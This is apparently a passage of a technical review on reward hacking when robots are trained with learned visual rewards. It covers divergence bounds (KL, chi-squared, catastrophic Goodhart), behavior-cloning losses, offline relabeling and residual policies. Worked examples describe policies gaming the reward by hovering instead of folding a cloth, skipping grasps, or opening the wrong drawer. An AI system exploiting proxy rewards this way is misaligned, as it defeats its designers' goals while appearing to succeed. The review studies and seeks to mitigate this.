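At a divergence of 0.02 nats the ceiling is 0.1, so if the learned reward rose by 0.15, the true reward rose by at least 0.05. The ceiling is 0.5 at 0.5 nats. At 2 nats it reaches 1, the full width of the range, and the inequality rules out nothing at that divergence or above. For many visual rewards, a width of 1 is too small. When the score and true success both run from 0 to 1, the score can be too high by 1 or too low by 1, so the error spans a width of 2 and all of these ceilings double.

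### Small changes over a long episode

The divergences that Luo and colleagues measured on the drawer task were for single decisions. The cabinet responds to a given movement in the same way whichever policy chose it, so the divergence for a whole rollout is the sum of the expected divergences at its decisions. With 75 decisions at about 2.15 nats each, the Robometer policies ended roughly 161 nats from their starting point. The first checkpoint, at 0.46 nats per decision, was already 35 nats away. (These figures include the intermediate denoising steps, so the divergence between the robot's movements alone may be smaller.)

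To keep a whole episode of 75 decisions within 0.02 nats, the policy could change by only about 0.0003 nats per decision. The training algorithm's target was 0.01 nats per denoising step at each update. With five denoising steps per decision, that adds up to 3.75 nats over the episode, so a single update of the intended size is too large for the inequality to be informative.

If the reward's error depended only on the outcome, we could calculate the ceiling from the divergence between the old and new outcome shares. That divergence is much smaller, about 0.09 nats, and gives a ceiling of 0.21. But computing the divergence requires outcome labels, and anyone who has those can measure the true reward directly.

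### A bound based on correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives a bound that, unlike the ceiling above, accounts for how good the reward was to begin with. It applies to any proxy, meaning a learned or hand-written stand-in for the true reward.

They argue that designers choose a proxy by picturing ordinary behavior and finding a score that tracks the goal there. In one of their simulations, self-driving cars merge onto a highway among human drivers. The true reward is a short average commute, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, but a policy trained on speed alone learned to stop a car on the on-ramp forever, which kept the highway fast and left everyone behind that car stuck.

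The formal requirement is that the proxy has a correlation r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Their distribution is the policy's occupancy measure,

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) E_π[ Σ_t γ^t 1{s_t = s, a_t = a} ],

where the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. A policy's average reward is the average over this distribution. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the distance from the reference policy's occupancy μ₀ by the chi-squared divergence,

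χ² = Σ (μ_π − μ₀)² / μ₀.

To derive the bound, put both rewards in standard units by subtracting their averages under the reference policy and dividing by their standard deviations there. Call the results z for the true reward and z̃ for the proxy. As in linear regression, the proxy splits into a part along the true reward and a remainder:

z̃ = r z + ε.

Under the reference policy the remainder ε averages zero, has no correlation with z, and has variance 1 − r². Averaging over the new policy gives G̃ = rG + E_π[ε], where G̃ and G are the standardized gains in proxy and true reward. The new policy can only raise the average of ε by visiting some states and actions more often than the reference policy did:

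E_π[ε] = Σ μ₀ (μ_π/μ₀ − 1) ε.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most the product of the standard deviations of its two factors, which are √χ² and √(1 − r²). Solving for the true gain gives

G ≥ ( G̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²) ) / r.

If r = 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² = 1, then the square-root term is 0.6, and the true reward has risen by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations.

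That is the best guarantee available at this distance, because the same inequality limits the proxy gain to √χ². If the proxy gain had been 0.6 or less, the bound would not have guaranteed any improvement. The bound guarantees improvement only when a policy achieves more than a fraction √(1 − r²) of the largest proxy gain possible at its distance. This fraction is 60% for r = 0.8 and 95% for r = 0.3.

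Maximizing the bound is equivalent to maximizing the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. The bound is zero for the reference policy, so a policy that maximizes it has a true reward at least as high as the reference policy's, but not necessarily higher. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every r between 0 and 1, there are environments where some policy would improve both the proxy and true rewards, but no policy brings the bound above zero.

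### Low error before training

Using the bound requires knowing r. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the proxy's mean squared error over the reference policy's behavior is at most a fraction δ of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − δ. A reward model trained on the reference policy's own rollouts will often meet this condition. A general-purpose visual reward learned from other robots and people may not. To check, someone has to label a sample of the demonstration policy's rollouts.

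Even a very high r does not make optimization safe. Luo and colleagues cite *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) for the general point that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimization, where regret is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best possible policy.

Suppose a demonstration policy folds a cloth in 50% of rollouts, visibly fails in 49% and hovers over the corner in 1%. The reward model is right about everything except hovering, which it scores as a success. On these rollouts, its mean squared error is 0.01 and its correlation with true success is 0.98. A policy that always hovers gets a perfect score but never folds the cloth. Its chi-squared divergence from the demonstration policy is 99. Under the bound, the true reward can fall by at most 1.01 standard deviations at that distance. The actual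 fall, from 50% to zero, is exactly one standard deviation, so the bound is nearly exact here, and the high correlation offers no protection once the policy has moved this far.

### A failure can grow while the average improves

The bound covers only the average true reward, which in the drawer task is the success rate. If each rollout is given the mean Robometer score of its outcome class, as in the earlier illustration, Robometer's correlation with success under the initial policy is 0.70. Training changed the outcome shares by a chi-squared divergence of 0.19 and raised the average score by 0.43 standard deviations. Given these three numbers, the bound guarantees that success rose by at least 6.6 percentage points, and the actual increase was 10.0 points.

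Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in true reward below the reference policy's level. By this definition, with success as the true reward, no reward hacking occurred on the drawer task, but wrong-object failures rose by 10.2 points in the same runs.

A designer who cares about that failure has to include it in the true reward. If opening the wrong drawer counts as −1, a success as 1 and anything else as 0, Robometer's correlation with the true reward drops from 0.70 to 0.12. With this true reward, the average hardly changes in training, and the bound no longer guarantees any gain. Whether Robometer looks like a fairly good proxy or a nearly useless one therefore depends on how the true reward is defined.

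### Similar actions, different states

A KL penalty usually compares the actions that two policies would choose in the same situation. Occupancy measures also reflect which situations each policy reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes. The true reward is a standard measure of health risk, while the proxy puts weight on the cost of insulin. A policy can give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each decision, so that its actions stay close to the reference, but the effects build up until the patient's glucose is typically far outside the healthy range.

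They also prove that this weakness is general. For almost any penalty on the divergence between action distributions, however steeply it rises, they construct an environment in which some policy improves the penalized objective but lowers the true reward.

The construction centers on a good state that the policy can leave permanently, at any step, for a bad state where the proxy reward is higher. Suppose the reference policy leaves with a probability of 1% per step and the new policy with 2%, with γ = 0.99. The KL divergence at each decision in the good state is only 0.004 nats, but the bad state's share of the discounted time spent in the two states rises from one half to two thirds. The policies differ only in the good state, so the penalty applies only there, while the policy collects the higher proxy reward at every step in the bad state.

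For language models, KL divergence over actions equals KL divergence over occupancy, because each sequence of tokens produces a different text and nothing about the text changes by chance. For robots the two can differ, because different movements can leave the objects in the same positions and a grasp can slip unpredictably. Whether a penalty covers actions or occupancy can therefore matter a good deal.

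### Chi-squared and KL divergence

The other choice is how to compare the two distributions. Where KL averages the logarithm of the ratio μ_π/μ₀, chi-squared averages the ratio itself, minus 1. The difference is largest for behavior that was once very rare. Here are three possible changes in how often a policy skips the grasp on the cloth task:

| Share of rollouts that skip the grasp | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
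|---|---|---|
| 10% → 50% | 0.51 | 1.8 |
| 0.1% → 10% | 0.37 | 9.8 |
| 1% → 100% | 4.6 | 99 |

By KL, the second change is smaller than the first. By chi-squared, it is more than five times larger.

Rare behavior needs the heavier penalty because it barely affects r. A reward model can be completely wrong about behavior that occurs in one rollout in a thousand and still correlate well with the true reward. The two penalties also lead to different optima. If a policy could take any distribution over outcomes, the optimum under a KL penalty would be the exponential tilt. Under a chi-squared penalty, an outcome's weight would rise only linearly with its score, so an outcome with an exceptionally high score would receive far less probability than under KL.

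### How the penalties compared in experiments

Action divergences are easy to compute from the two policies. To estimate occupancy divergences, Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. Its output estimates the logarithm of the occupancy ratio μ_π/μ₀. The algorithm lowers each step's reward in proportion to the estimated ratio, and alternates between updating the discriminator and the policy. Exponentiating the output to recover the ratio can produce enormous values, so the algorithm also clips the penalty and discards outliers.

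They compared the penalties in five environments: the traffic and insulin simulations, a pandemic simulation, a language model, and a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes but can stand in a spot that makes every tomato appear watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
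|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as action | 6.86 |
| Occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as action | 9.17 |
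| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, policies trained on the proxy reward did far worse than the reference policy on every task. All four penalties prevented this reward hacking, but on the glucose task the action penalties did not improve on the reference policy. The occupancy chi-squared penalty achieved 86% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only 11%.

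Switching from actions to occupancy made a larger difference on the glucose task than switching from KL to chi-squared. In the pandemic simulation, KL even did slightly better than chi-squared when Laidlaw and colleagues compared only the states visited. In the language model, chi-squared's main advantage was consistency. Its five runs had win rates between 52% and 54% against the reference model, while the KL runs ranged from 12% to 54%.

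These results are for the best penalty weight in each case, and finding that weight required the true reward. In traffic, the occupancy chi-squared penalty gave a median of −1.15 at a weight of 0.00004. Half that weight gave a similar median but runs that varied widely, and a quarter of it gave −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty. None of the experiments used a camera-based reward on a physical robot. In that setting, the discriminator would have to use images or estimated object positions to score how unusual a situation is, and its errors would distort the penalty.

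### Rewards with extreme values

The first ceiling assumed errors of limited size, and the correlation bound assumed rewards of finite variance. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when errors can be arbitrarily large, what a KL limit achieves depends on how quickly very high values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t, and light-tailed otherwise.

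Suppose a policy differs from the reference policy only in that it scores above 1,000 in one rollout out of 1,000. Those rollouts add at least 1 to its average score. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is about 1 nat if the reference has a light tail, scoring above t with probability e^(−t), but only 0.013 nats if it has a heavy tail, with probability t^(−3). Scoring above a million in one rollout out of a million also adds at least 1 to the average. The divergence is then still about 1 nat with the light tail, but falls to 0.00003 nats with the heavy tail.

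Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever the reference distribution is heavy-tailed, some distribution within any KL limit, however small, has an arbitrarily high average. If the reference distribution is light-tailed, a KL limit also limits the average, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. So if the learned reward's errors are heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, a policy can earn an enormous learned reward while its true reward is no better than the reference policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

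Kwa and colleagues also prove a more encouraging theorem. If the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward is unbounded, then relaxing the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. Their proof of catastrophic Goodhart shows that bad policies exist near the reference policy, but training may not find them. Two language reward models they examined appeared mostly light-tailed.

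Measuring KL divergence over occupancy instead of actions does not remove the problem. A limit on chi-squared divergence bounds the gain when the variance is finite. In the heavy-tailed example, obtaining a score above 1,000 once in 1,000 rollouts requires a KL divergence of 0.013 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 1,000.

A visual reward between 0 and 1 has no tail, so catastrophic Goodhart cannot happen. By the first inequality in this section, any increase in its average error must go to zero as the KL divergence does. VIP's reward is not confined to this range, but its undiscounted total over a rollout cannot exceed the initial distance to the goal image. The limit is looser when a score of up to 1 is given at every step, since the total over 300 steps can reach 300.

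The encouraging theorem doesn't apply to these rewards, however, because success cannot rise above 100% and the reward's errors are not independent of the true outcome. A score capped at 1 can overrate only a failure. A policy can also exploit a bounded reward without extreme scores. The hovering policy in the earlier example scored no higher than a real fold would. It was 4.6 nats from the demonstration policy, well beyond the 2 nats at which the first inequality stops being informative.

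### When no penalty weight works

A guarantee against getting worse is of limited use if the penalty also prevents improvement. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests in four small grid worlds whether an occupancy penalty can prevent decline while still allowing improvement. The paper's own defense instead rejects a new experience if learning from it would lead to behavior that scores lower under the agent's current estimates.

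For each of ten random seeds, they trained three policies:

- a frozen policy, which learned in a version of the game without the exploit and then stopped learning;
- a hacking policy, which learned from the observed reward in the full game;
- an intended policy, which learned from the true reward.

They scored each policy by its observed reward J minus λD, where D is its distance from the frozen policy. A seed passed if the intended policy scored higher than the other two for at least one positive λ. To estimate occupancy, they made the policies random in one of two ways. A softmax policy chooses better-rated actions more often, while an ε-greedy policy takes a random action 5% of the time and the best-rated action otherwise. The table gives the share of seeds that passed.

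| Policy and distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty has to satisfy two conditions. It must be weak enough for the intended policy to beat the frozen one, and strong enough for the intended policy to beat the hacking one. With subscripts O for intended, F for frozen and H for hacking, and with the hacking policy further away than the intended one, this means

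(J_H − J_O)/(D_H − D_O) < λ < (J_O − J_F)/D_O.

Suppose the frozen policy earns an observed reward of 10, the intended policy earns 12 at a distance of 1, and the hacking policy earns 30 at a distance of 3. Ranking the intended policy above the frozen one requires a weight λ below 2, and ranking it above the hacking one requires λ above 9, so no weight works. If the hacking policy were at a distance of 20 instead, any λ between 0.95 and 2 would work. When the hacking policy earns more observed reward than the intended policy, a suitable weight exists only if the intended policy gains more observed reward per unit of distance.

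This is difficult in Rocks and Diamonds. Each delivered diamond gives a reward of 1 per step and each rock gives −1, but a switch changes the observed reward for a rock to 10, while the true reward still favors diamonds. Because the observed reward is so large, the hacking policy would have to be many times further from the frozen policy than the intended one is.

The poor result for Tomato Watering contrasts with the success that Laidlaw and colleagues had in a similar game. Their reference policy learned from the true reward, and they then made 10% of its actions random. It could improve mostly by making fewer random moves, so the intended behavior may have remained close to the reference policy. The tests also differ because Opryshko and colleagues ranked three fixed policies instead of training with the penalty. Their result therefore does not rule out an intermediate policy that improves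 on the frozen one without hacking.

Passing the test would not make a penalty safe either. On the drawer task, using Robometer's mean scores and a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the penalized score is 0.32 for the initial policy, 0.46 for a policy that always succeeds, and 0.41 for one that always opens the wrong drawer. The fully successful policy ranks first of the three, but the optimum under that penalty is a mixture, which opened the wrong drawer in 37% of rollouts in the earlier illustration.

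## Behavior-cloning losses on the demonstration data

Many robotics methods use the recorded demonstrations directly, instead of using a KL penalty to compare the trained policy with a reference policy. These methods keep applying the behavior-cloning loss, which trains a policy to reproduce demonstrated actions, while the robot practices.

### The combined objective

Most of these methods train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. The critic Q(s, a) estimates how much reward the robot will collect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. When the reward is a learned visual one, the critic inherits its errors. The policy maximizes

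E_{s∼B}[ Q(s, π(s)) ] + α E_{(s,a)∼D}[ ln π(a | s) ],

where B is the replay buffer (a store of states from the robot's practice), D is the set of demonstrations and α is the weight on imitation. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread, the second term amounts to a penalty on the squared distance between the demonstrated action and the policy's average action.

To see how this differs from a KL penalty, write both as averages over states. A KL penalty on actions averages over the states that the trained policy visits:

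β E_{s∼π}[ KL( π(·|s) ‖ π₀(·|s) ) ].

The cloning loss, apart from a constant, is

α E_{s∼D}[ KL( π_D(·|s) ‖ π(·|s) ) ],

where π_D is the distribution of demonstrated actions. The average now runs over demonstrated states. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes such a term as keeping the policy close to the experts' actions in states that the experts visited. It says nothing directly about any other state.

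The cloning loss also reverses the order of the two policies in the KL divergence. The KL penalty rules out any action that the reference policy never takes, while the cloning loss becomes infinite only when the policy never takes a demonstrated action. If every demonstrated action is a grasp and the policy grasps half the time, the loss is ln 2 (about 0.69), regardless of what the policy does otherwise.

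### A two-state example

A simplified version of the cloth-folding task has two states. In the start state, the gripper is above the near corner of the cloth, and in every demonstration it then grasps that corner. In the missed state, which does not appear in the demonstrations, the gripper has moved on without the cloth.

The robot enters the missed state if it skips the grasp or if the grasp slips, which happens in 10% of attempts. If the grasp holds, the robot completes the fold. From the missed state, it can go back and fold the cloth or hover over the far corner. The reward model scores a fold at 0.6 and hovering at 0.9.

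The cloning loss has no term for the missed state, so the best policy always hovers there, whatever the value of α. A KL penalty does apply in that state. If the demonstration policy would hover there 20% of the time, the best policy for β = 0.5 hovers there 31% of the time.

Hovering also makes the missed state worth reaching. Skipping the grasp leads to a score of 0.9, while attempting it leads to an average of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63. If p is the probability of attempting the grasp, the policy maximizes

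0.63p + 0.9(1 − p) + α ln p,

which gives p = α/0.27, up to a maximum of 1. With α = 0.1, the robot skips the grasp on purpose in 63% of rollouts. With α at 0.27 or above, it never does, but it still hovers in the 10% of rollouts where the grasp slips. The KL penalty rules out deliberate skipping because the demonstration policy never skips, and only about 3% of rollouts end in hovering.

A real policy is a single network, so training it to grasp in the start state also affects what it does in the missed state. That effect could help, but the objective doesn't control it. The KL penalty has a related weakness, because the demonstration policy is extrapolating in states that no demonstration reached and may be a poor guide there.

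### Fixed and fading weights

The simplest choice is to keep α fixed, which researchers usually do for reasons unrelated to faulty rewards. Haldar, Mathur and colleagues explain in *Watch and Match* (2022) that reinforcement learning often starts with a cloned policy but an untrained critic. The policy moves toward actions that the critic happens to score highly and soon loses the demonstrated behavior. In their simulations, the reward measured how well images of the rollout matched images of the demonstrations. Starting from a cloned policy made little difference unless they kept the cloning loss during reinforcement learning.

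A second option is to reduce the weight over time. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, introduced a method called DAPG, short for demonstration augmented policy gradient. At iteration k, it weights the demonstrated actions by

0.1 × 0.95^k × (the largest advantage in the current batch),

where an action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average in the same state. Rajeswaran and colleagues reason that the demonstrated actions are at least as good as the policy's own at first, but that imitation would hold back a policy that has caught up with the demonstrator.

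DAPG trained a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom to move a ball, turn a pen, open a door and hammer a nail. The simulator provided the true reward, based on whether the task was complete. With 25 demonstrations per task, the hand reached 90% success in 30 to 55 iterations, equivalent to about three to six hours of robot time. Without demonstrations, it took 16 to 98 hours, even with hand-designed rewards for partial progress. By the time DAPG reached 90% success, the factor 0.95^k had fallen to between 6% and 21% of its initial value.

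Fading makes sense when the reward is true, but with a learned reward it turns the objective into maximizing the learned score alone. Suppose α starts at 1 in the two-state example, shrinks by 5% per iteration, and the policy always reaches the current optimum. The policy starts choosing to skip the grasp at iteration 26, and by iteration 50 it does so in over 70% of rollouts. The decay factor depends only on the iteration number, so it keeps shrinking even if true success is falling.

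### ROT's adaptive weight

Haldar and colleagues wanted a weight that would adjust itself. Their method, Regularized Optimal Transport (ROT), keeps a frozen copy π₀ of the cloned policy. It sets the weight w to the share of sampled replay-buffer states in which

Q(s, π₀(s)) > Q(s, π(s)),

that is, where the critic scores the cloned action above the current policy's action. The policy then maximizes

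(1 − w) E_{s∼B}[ Q(s, π(s)) ] − αw E_{(s,a)∼D}[ ‖a − π(s)‖² ],

with α = 0.03. If the cloned action scores higher in a quarter of the states, the critic's term gets a weight of 0.75 and the cloning loss gets 0.0075.

This rule responds the same way to an exploit and an improvement, because both raise the critic's estimate. Once the robot has learned to hover, a critic trained on the faulty reward scores hovering higher than the cloned action, so w falls and the cloning loss weakens. If a policy chooses the highest-scoring action in every state, the cloned action never scores higher and w is zero. The policy that is best for the learned reward alone is therefore also a solution of ROT's objective. In the two-state example, that policy always skips the grasp and hovers. A fixed α of 0.27 would have prevented this.

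Shortcuts are less of a danger with ROT's own reward, which comes from matching the demonstration's images, because a shortcut has to look like the demonstration to score well. With a general-purpose reward such as Robometer, a shortcut can score well without that resemblance.

ROT succeeded 90.1% of the time on average across 14 tasks on a physical arm, with one demonstration and one hour of practice per task, compared with 36.1% for cloning alone. Success was much lower on the hardest peg-insertion task and on pressing a switch. Haldar and colleagues suggest that the camera could not show whether the peg was in the box or behind it. A visual reward is easy to exploit in that case, but low success could also mean that the reward gave the robot too little information to learn from.

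In simulation, the adaptive weight matched and sometimes beat a carefully tuned linear decay, with more consistent results on the Meta-World manipulation tasks. These experiments compared how quickly policies learned from the same image-matching reward, so they don't show which weight would best resist a reward that favors the wrong behavior.

### Letting the critic choose the action

Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, did away with the cloning loss. They train an imitation policy, freeze it and train a new policy beside it. At each step both policies propose an action, and the robot takes the one that the critic scores higher. The critic's training target makes the same choice at the next state s′:

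r + γ max{ Q(s′, a_imitation), Q(s′, a_new) }.

All their tasks used a true reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. On physical robots, hand-written success detectors supplied it.

Hu and colleagues recorded how often the robot took the imitation policy's action during training. The share was low at first because the new policy easily found actions whose values the untrained critic overestimated. It rose as the critic improved, then declined in most tasks as the new policy got better, but never reached zero. In the hardest task, where a physical robot hung a cloth on a hook, the share kept rising throughout training.

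The early dip means the imitation policy had the least influence when the critic was least accurate. ROT compares the same two kinds of value, so its weight could start low for the same reason. Haldar and colleagues, however, intended the weight to favor the cloned policy early on.

The recovery also depended on the true reward. When the robot tried an overrated action, it did not finish the task and received no reward, so the critic lowered its estimate. If a visual reward model overrates the same action, practice reinforces the critic's error. The imitation policy then keeps the robot from choosing an action with a lower learned value, but not from failing the task.

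The imitation policy also does not keep the robot near the demonstrations for long. Hu and colleagues repeated two simulated tasks using imitation policies that were trained on clumsier demonstrations and succeeded less than half as often. With the better demonstrations still in the replay buffer, the robot learned more slowly but ended up with similar success. The ability to outgrow poor imitation is an advantage when the reward is correct, but it would also let the robot abandon good imitation if the reward were faulty.

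The cloth-hanging results show that a drop in success below imitation is not enough to diagnose exploitation of a learned reward. The cloned policy succeeded in 65% of trials and Hu and colleagues' method in 85%. A third policy, which they fine-tuned with a cloning loss and an adaptive weight like ROT's, reached 35%. It used a different image network from the cloned policy, so 65% was not its exact starting point. Its reward came from the success detector, so a faulty learned reward does not explain its low success.

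Hu and colleagues also compared rewards on four Meta-World tasks. Fine-tuning with a cloning loss and the true reward did about as well as their method. ROT, which combines a similar cloning loss with the image-matching reward, did much worse than their method within 60,000 steps. Adding the image-matching reward to the true reward did not help and sometimes hurt performance. The cloning loss evidently did not make up for the missing true reward, but ROT may have just learned more slowly.

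### Training on a relabeled log

A stricter way to stay near the data is to let the policy learn without any practice. A visual reward model scores every step in a fixed log of robot data, which researchers call relabeling, and an offline reinforcement learning algorithm trains on the result. One common algorithm, Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), estimates each logged action's advantage A(s, a) and then maximizes

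E_{(s,a)∼log}[ exp(A(s, a)/η) ln π(a | s) ],

where η controls how strongly the advantages matter. This is the cloning loss with a weight on each action. The reward can make some logged actions count for more than others, but it cannot add new ones. Within each state, the ideal result is an exponential tilt of the logged actions.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, used relabeling to test a learned reward called DiTaR. It learns from videos of robots performing tasks, with instructions but no recorded actions. One part of the model compresses a short clip into a description of the changes that matter for the task. Another part predicts that description from the preceding frames and the instruction. If e_t is the prediction error at time t, the reward is

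exp(−e_t) − exp(−e_{t−4}),

so the robot earns reward when its behavior comes to look more like what the model expects for the task.

They used a Franka arm to record 150 demonstrations of three tabletop tasks, such as putting a bottle on a plate. They scored the demonstrations with four learned rewards and ran the same IQL training on each version, without using a true reward. The table gives the success rates over 30 trials per reward.

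| Learned reward | What it scores | Success |
|---|---|---|
| DiTaR | change in fit with expected task behavior | 83.3% |
| ReWiND | estimated progress | 43.3% |
| Diffusion Reward | certainty of a video model about the next frames | 26.7% |
| VIPER | likelihood of the video under a video model | 16.7% |

The reward matters even when the policy can learn only from logged actions. But the comparison includes neither plain cloning nor a true reward. Plain cloning would have been easy to add, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every advantage zero and every weight 1. Without it, we can't tell whether the lower three results are better or worse than imitation alone.

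Li, Wang and colleagues included a baseline without a learned reward when they trained policies with reinforcement learning in simulation. Every policy received the simulator's true reward for success and an exploration bonus. On Meta-World, adding DiTaR raised final success from 56.8% to 94.3%, while adding VIPER lowered it to 39.9% and adding Diffusion Reward lowered it to 13.1%. A learned reward can therefore reduce success even when the policy also receives the true reward. These runs do not show whether keeping the policy close to the demonstrations would have made the drop smaller.

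### What the log can rule out

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested offline training with the true reward replaced by zeros, random numbers or its own negative. They trained about 16,000 policies in total. On data from near-optimal policies, all five algorithms, including IQL, reached expert-level performance with wrong rewards on two of three simulated locomotion tasks.

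They prove that this happens if the algorithm is conservative enough to avoid leaving the data over the long run and every policy that stays within the data is close to optimal. The reward then has little effect on how well the learned policy performs. When the data came from a more varied mix of policies, wrong rewards generally gave worse results than the true one. On Meta-World, with 10 clean and 100 noisy scripted trajectories per task, IQL's success declined gradually as the reward became more wrong, though it was often not far below that of behavior cloning.

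DiTaR's demonstrations look like the favorable case, yet success ranged from 17% to 83% depending on the reward. The theorem assumes plenty of data and a sufficiently cautious algorithm, and 150 demonstrations may be too few. If a poor reward puts most of the weight on a few steps, the policy may fail because it learns too little about the others, such as when to close the gripper, rather than because it discovers a shortcut.

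Offline training does prevent the policy from searching for new shortcuts. If the robot never hovers over an unfolded cloth in the logged rollouts, the reward model never scores that behavior. The robot may still end up there after a grasp slips, and it may act badly, but no reward reinforces what it does. This protection is weaker if the method can move away from the logged actions. For example, *Dream2Reward* (2026) adjusts the policy's actions at run time toward higher critic scores, which can take them beyond anything in the log.

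Offline training cannot guarantee that a policy will avoid failures already in the log, and researchers often include failures on purpose. To test Robometer, Liang and colleagues trained policies on expert demonstrations mixed with failed attempts. *Dream2Reward* combines 50 demonstrations per task with 50 rollouts from an imitation policy, some of them failures. Both studies label the data with learned rewards. A policy can learn from the failures what to avoid, but only if the reward model gives them low scores.

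When Luo and colleagues reweighted the initial policy's recorded rollouts on the drawer task by their Robometer scores, wrong-object failures made up a larger share of the data. Offline training on the same rollouts could therefore favor this error, even without new rollouts.

Discarding low-scoring rollouts before cloning wouldn't solve this either. Robometer's published training recipe ends an episode when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In another set of drawer rollouts, Luo and colleagues found that 89% of wrong-object failures passed this threshold, compared with 73% of successes. Cloning only the rollouts that passed would therefore raise the ratio of wrong-object failures to successes in the training data.

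## Residual policies and steering of a frozen policy

With a cloning loss, reinforcement learning can still change every weight of the demonstration policy. Other methods freeze that policy and train a second, usually much smaller network to adjust its actions. A residual policy adds a learned correction to each action of the frozen policy. Steering works on policies that turn random noise into actions, and learns which noise to feed them. Engineers use both methods mainly to make training faster and more stable. Because both restrict what the robot can learn, they might also make it harder for the robot to exploit errors in the learned reward.

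### Adding a correction

In state s, the frozen base policy proposes an action π_b(s), and the robot executes

a = π_b(s) + f(s), with |f_i(s)| ≤ b in every dimension i of the action.

The training gradient passes only through the correction f, so the base policy stays fixed and can be any program that outputs an action. In *Residual Policy Learning*, Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018) used this residual form to improve existing controllers, including some hand-written ones, and let the correction be as large as an ordinary action. In one simulated task, a controller designed for normal friction pushed a slippery block off the table instead of to its target. After a million simulator steps, the learned correction had fixed this.

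Silver and colleagues did not want learning to make a good controller worse, so they took two precautions. They initialized the last layer of f to zero, so the robot starts out behaving exactly like the base policy. They also trained the critic alone until its error fell below a threshold, because an untrained critic would push the correction in arbitrary directions. Neither precaution helps much against a faulty learned reward. A critic with a low error accurately predicts returns under the faulty reward, and training then moves the correction away from zero to increase those returns.

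Unlike a KL penalty, which confines the policy to the demonstration policy's support, the bound b lets a residual policy take any action within b of the base action, even one that the demonstration policy never takes.

### How small corrections add up

Suppose the robot makes 75 decisions per episode and the correction can shift the gripper by at most 2 mm at each one. How far the gripper can end up from its original path depends on how the base policy responds to being off course. If the base undoes a fraction k of the deviation d at each step, and the correction always pushes in the same direction, then

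d_{t+1} = (1 − k) d_t + 2 mm.

| Response of the base policy | k | Deviation after 75 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Commands absolute positions | 1 | 2 mm |
| Undoes a tenth of the deviation per step | 0.1 | 20 mm |
| Replays recorded movements | 0 | 150 mm |
| Increases the deviation by 2% per step | −0.02 | 342 mm |

The last row could describe a cloned policy that has drifted into unfamiliar states and responds badly to them.

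On the cloth task, the robot can fail with a much smaller deviation, at most 2 mm from the base policy in any action. Five upward corrections of that size raise the gripper by a centimeter, so it closes above the cloth even though the command to close it hasn't changed. If the base policy replays recorded movements, the robot then carries the empty gripper to the far corner, which is the shortcut that earned reward under VIP.

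### Corrections to a cloned policy

In *Residual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues replaced the hand-written controller with a policy cloned from demonstrations. The correction network receives the base action, readings from the robot's own sensors, and the visual features the cloned network learned. It outputs a Gaussian distribution, and the algorithm scales samples from it by the spread of the demonstrated actions and a factor c. Alakuijala and colleagues tried values of c from 0.01 to 1. A small c makes small corrections more likely but sets no hard limit on their size.

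The experiments covered seven simulated tasks, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Success dropped little, if at all, at the start of training and then rose above that of the base policy. Fine-tuning the whole cloned network instead reduced success to almost zero, because the untrained critic shared the network's visual features and destroyed them. Freezing the base solved this problem, which can occur even when the reward is correct.

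The corrections also made successful episodes 21% shorter on average. The reward had no term for speed, but discounting makes a reward worth more the sooner it arrives. A small correction can evidently optimize for properties of the reward that its designers did not emphasize.

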